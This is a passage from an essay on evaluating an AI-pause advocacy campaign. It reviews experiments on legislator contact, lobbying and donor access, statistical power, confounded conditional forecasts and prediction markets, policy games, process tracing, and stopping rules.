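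Pause campaigners often quote national polls, but this experiment suggests that local poll results can make legislators more or less willing to support a policy. A legislator who learns that most local voters oppose a pause may become less willing to support one. The group could test this by giving a random half of legislators local results about both a treaty-based pause and a domestic one.

Legislators may pass such information on, which would make the comparison less reliable. In a 2014 reanalysis of the New Mexico data, Alexander Coppock concluded that legislators had passed it on, and that the total effect was nearly twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had estimated. But a coding error had made all legislators look equally close in ideology. In *Information Spillovers* (2016), Coppock corrected the error and found too little evidence to conclude that indirect exposure had changed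 anyone's behaviour.

Contact from constituents also seems to affect how legislators vote. *Writing your representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two trials in which researchers randomly chose which state legislators would hear from volunteers about a bill. Votes in favour rose by 20 percentage points in New Hampshire and 12 in Michigan. In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, Bergan (2015) reports that the Michigan effect did not depend on the legislator's party or on how competitive the district was.

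Lobbyists have done worse. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two states. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed legislators in person on four of 16 bills, chosen at random for each legislator. A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to other legislators. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators information about education funding and asked them to support it on Twitter. None of the lobbyists had a significant effect on legislators' public positions.

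Camp and colleagues conclude that the same information worked when it came from the staff member, but their evidence is weak. Legislators co-sponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills on which the staff member was due to brief them, compared with 16.3 per cent in the control group. However, by chance, some of the staff member's bills were unusually popular. After allowing for that, the difference was 4.0 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be zero.

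The Twitter experiments illustrate a different problem, which is that a test can't show much about an outcome that rarely happens. Fewer than 4 per cent of legislators in any group tweeted their support, and in the last experiment nobody did.

Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested an earlier step, whether campaigners get to meet anyone important. In 2013 the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns, about a bill to ban a chemical. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three with similar politics, then randomly chose one office in each group to learn that the visitors were donors. The other two learned only that the visitors were constituents.

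The donors met a member of Congress or a chief of staff in eight of 64 offices (12.5 per cent), and the constituents in three of 127 (2.4 per cent). The donors did not get more meetings overall, but they met more senior people. These numbers are small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but a gap that large would rarely arise by chance.

Access to legislators does not necessarily influence what they do, though. Only nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the experiment, and the proportion was the same whether or not their offices knew about the donations. Kalla and Broockman say this is too few to show whether access affects legislation. A pause campaign that counted meetings would also be unable to tell whether they affected legislation.

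Their procedure is worth copying. Before looking at the results, they ranked officials by seniority, and two people who did not know which offices had heard about the donors sorted the meetings into those ranks. They also deceived nobody, because the donors and the meetings were real. If a campaign invented constituents for an experiment and was caught, it would damage the trust it was trying to measure.

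All these experiments concerned subjects that few voters follow closely. A vote to halt frontier AI would attract the attention of party leaders, donors and the press, so a phone call might matter much less. Camp and colleagues point out that their lobbyists intervened after most of the drafting was over. A treaty clause would probably be kept or cut during drafting, a stage that none of these experiments covered.

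### How small an effect a test can detect

A campaign can do harm through effects too small for most experiments to detect. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, and treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. To compare two percentages by this standard, the number of people needed in each group is about

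n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people in the two groups who support a policy. If a message lowers support from 50 to 48 per cent, the formula gives

7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2496) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

The group therefore needs about 19,600 people to detect a 2-point fall reliably. That is expensive but possible online. An experiment with 1,700 people in each group would reliably detect only changes of about 5 points or more.

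Legislators are much scarcer. If the group briefed 50 senators and left the other 50 alone, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 28 percentage points. Using all 535 members of Congress would lower that minimum to about 12 points. Michigan has 148 legislators, so with an even split the minimum there would be about 23 points, almost twice the effect of the phone calls. In small trials, statistically significant estimates also tend to be too large, because smaller estimates don't reach significance.

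Districts are scarce too, and people in the same district tend to have similar opinions. If 2 per cent of the variation in opinion is between districts and the group surveys 100 people in each, it needs about three times as many people as before (1 + 99 × 0.02), or 29,000 in each half of the experiment. That would require more than 580 districts, but the House of Representatives has only 435.

Two methods can make a small sample more informative. If party and past votes explain three quarters of the variation in how senators vote, adjusting for them halves the smallest detectable difference from 28 points to 14. Kalla and Broockman compared similar offices for this reason. Camp and colleagues randomised combinations of legislator and bill, so 81 legislators and 16 bills gave them 1,296 observations. A pause campaign could do the same with a range of AI bills. But a briefing on one bill may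 affect a legislator's view of the next, and 16 decisions by one person contain less information than one decision each by 16 people.

The group should also report the range of effects that its data allow. The veteran's briefings changed support by an estimated −1.2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −5 to +3. That rules out a large benefit but not a 5-point loss, which a campaigner could overlook by reading "no significant effect" as "no harm".

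### Forecasts with and without the policy

For the last step, the effect on risk, the group could ask for two conditional forecasts, the chance of a catastrophe if Congress enacts the bill and the chance if it doesn't. The difference between them can be a badly misleading measure of the bill's effect, because governments may adopt a policy precisely when the danger has risen.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI turns out to be highly dangerous. Suppose also that a pause would cut the risk by a quarter whether the danger is high or low, but that Congress is much more likely to enact a pause if the danger is high.

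| Danger | Chance that Congress enacts a pause | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 per cent | 40 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Low | 10 per cent | 4 per cent | 3 per cent |

If Congress enacts a pause, the chance that the danger is high rises to 72 per cent, and the overall risk is (0.72 × 30) + (0.28 × 3), or about 22 per cent. If it does not, the chance is 16 per cent, and the risk is (0.16 × 40) + (0.84 × 4), or about 10 per cent. Perfectly accurate forecasts would therefore make the pause appear to double the risk, even though enacting it whatever the danger would reduce the risk from 14.8 to 11.1 per cent.

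The error can also flatter a policy, as it may have done when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about an enforced international halt.

Betting markets don't solve this. Some people would like to choose policies by conditional markets, in which the organisers cancel all bets and return the money unless the policy goes ahead. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which the odds of a nuclear attack appear to depend on whether Hillary Clinton becomes president, when the attack and her election both depend on who leads North Korea. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight describes a market on the risk of nuclear war if President Trump enforced a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider both the danger of the zone itself and the possibility that a president who declared one might be inclined to take other risks.

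Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision does not remove the problem, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads, and otherwise always lands tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay its bettors a dollar if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin. A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B, because if other traders find out that B always lands tails, its price will fall below A's and the trader will get a refund.

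The economist Robin Hanson, who invented this way of making decisions, accepts that such bias exists but thinks serious cases are rare. In Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that it arises only when the people deciding know something that the market doesn't. He would let them trade, so that prices reflect what they know, and have them announce exactly when they will decide. He would also randomly reject about 5 per cent of the proposals that would otherwise be accepted, to give traders a reason to estimate honestly what happens without a policy. He concedes that forecasts of what happens with the policy could still be biased.

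Congress will not decide by lottery whether to drop a pause. It might let regulators randomise smaller decisions, such as which data centres they inspect first, and forecasts about those decisions would be easier to trust. For the pause itself, the group can ask forecasters to suppose a particular level of danger and then estimate the risk with and without the law. In the invented example, these estimates would show the true reduction of a quarter at both levels of danger. This method works only to the extent that forecasters hold constant everything else that affects both the law and the risk.

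One study with this structure is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models reached certain capabilities. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, the experts' forecasts fell back close to the original level when the scenario also included safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

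The experts compared worlds with similarly capable AI, so rising danger probably explains less of the difference than it would in a plain forecast. The result is still expert opinion about screening, whose effects nobody has observed. A pause is harder to forecast this way because it is meant to change the capabilities that this study held fixed.

### Games with human players

A role-playing game can reveal ways a policy could fail that nobody included in the forecast. People with experience of politics, AI companies and diplomacy could play Congress, the White House, the developers and the Chinese government, and respond to the treaty campaign over several imagined years. Some players might find a way to limit the halt to the US, or to use its military exemption for a secret project. Campaigners could then close that gap in the next draft.

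Researchers have played Intelligence Rising, a game about the AI race, dozens of times. Its organisers report that races between players made the imagined worlds less stable. The organisers also wrote the rules, so part of the result may come from what they already believed about racing.

Games are much worse at measuring how often something would happen. If 20 games included the campaign and 20 did not, the share ending in a domestic halt would have to differ by at least about 44 percentage points for the comparison to detect it reliably. Players also know that they can't start a real war or lose a real election, which may make them bolder than the officials they represent. A group should use games to find objections to its plan, then look for real evidence of how serious those objections are.

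### Tracing what happened afterwards

After a bill passes or fails, the group will want to know whether it made a difference. It can use process tracing, which means working out from documents, interviews and dates how an outcome came about, and checking which explanation best fits the evidence. This method would suit the question of whether the Sanders moratorium led Senator Warner to propose milder AI bills.

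A draft written before Warner's staff had heard of the moratorium would rule that explanation out. The best evidence for it would be a memo in which they recommended a mild bill to keep colleagues from backing the moratorium, because they would be unlikely to have written one if the explanation were false.

Suppose that, before looking, an investigator puts the chance that the moratorium influenced him at 30 per cent. The investigator would expect to find such a memo 20 per cent of the time if it did, and 1 per cent of the time if it did not. Finding one raises the chance of influence to

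(0.3 × 0.2) / [ (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.7 × 0.01) ] ≈ 90 per cent

Finding nothing lowers the estimate only to about 26 per cent, since most staff never write such things down. The investigator should choose these figures before opening the files and should not work for the campaign. Politicians' accounts need particular care, because politicians have reasons to credit a popular movement or deny giving in to an unpopular one.

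*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, explains why even careful evaluators struggle to judge advocacy. A good campaign may fail for years and then succeed because of an event that nobody planned. Many groups work on the same issue, so it is hard to say which deserves the credit. Opponents also learn, so a tactic that worked once may fail the next time. Teles and Schmitt therefore recommend judging an organisation's skill and adaptability over a long period, instead of scoring each project by its results.

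That is sensible advice for a donor choosing between groups whose goal is known to be good. It helps less when the donor doesn't know whether a campaign would do good or harm, because a more skilled group does more damage if its campaign is harmful.

### Proxies for a catastrophe

Even combined, these tests can't directly measure whether a policy changes the risk of an AI catastrophe. Criminologists could count arrests in the Scared Straight trials because teenagers commit crimes every year. Nobody can count AI catastrophes that way, so every test has to use a proxy, something measurable that people believe is connected to the risk.

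Forecasters can make that belief explicit. The company Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether AI models help people with laboratory work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted the trial's results and said how such results would change their estimates of the likelihood of a human-caused epidemic. They thought an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful. Superforecasters predicted the actual results more accurately than biosecurity and virology specialists did.

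Another trial can reveal an error in the first half of that chain by measuring the fivefold effect. The second half, from success in a laboratory to an outbreak, remains a judgement. A forecaster's success in predicting the trial is some reason to trust their forecast of an outbreak, but not a strong one.

For a pause, the proxies might include how many known faults safety researchers can remove, how far capabilities jump when a company resumes training, and how many advanced chips leave the country. The group should agree with critics beforehand on how to interpret each proxy. Otherwise, if safety researchers published twice as many papers during a pause, supporters could call it progress and critics could reply that the papers were about models too weak to matter.

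### Acting before the results are in

A campaign can't wait for all of this evidence, much of which will appear only after it has begun, but it can start with steps that are easy to undo. A private briefing or a trial in a few districts commits the movement to less than a national advertising campaign, which may fix the public's idea of AI safety for years. Similarly, a law with an expiry date is easier to undo than one that lasts until Congress repeals it, though chips and researchers that had moved abroad might stay there after the law expired.

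The group should base its conditions for stopping on the results it wrote down at the start. For instance, if the treaty clause is removed from the bill, the group withdraws its support and says so publicly. Someone outside the campaign should decide whether the condition has been met, because the staff's jobs would depend on the decision. Announcing the condition early might also give legislators who want the group's support a reason to keep the clause.

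Checking results more often raises the chance of a false alarm. A campaign with no effect has a 5 per cent chance of producing a significant result at one check, but about a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one over five checks as data accumulate. The group should fix the number of checks in advance. It may still accept more false alarms about harm than about success, because suspending a harmless campaign for a month does less damage than continuing a harmful one for a year.

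The group should also estimate how much of the campaign's effect it would lose by waiting. In the earlier example, knowing the answer about unilateral pauses for certain doubled the expected reduction in risk. If the campaign loses 5 per cent of its remaining effect each month, a wait of a little over 13 months cancels that gain. If the answer would take longer than that, the group would do better to campaign without it. Holding briefings in a random order avoids this loss, because the group learns while it campaigns.
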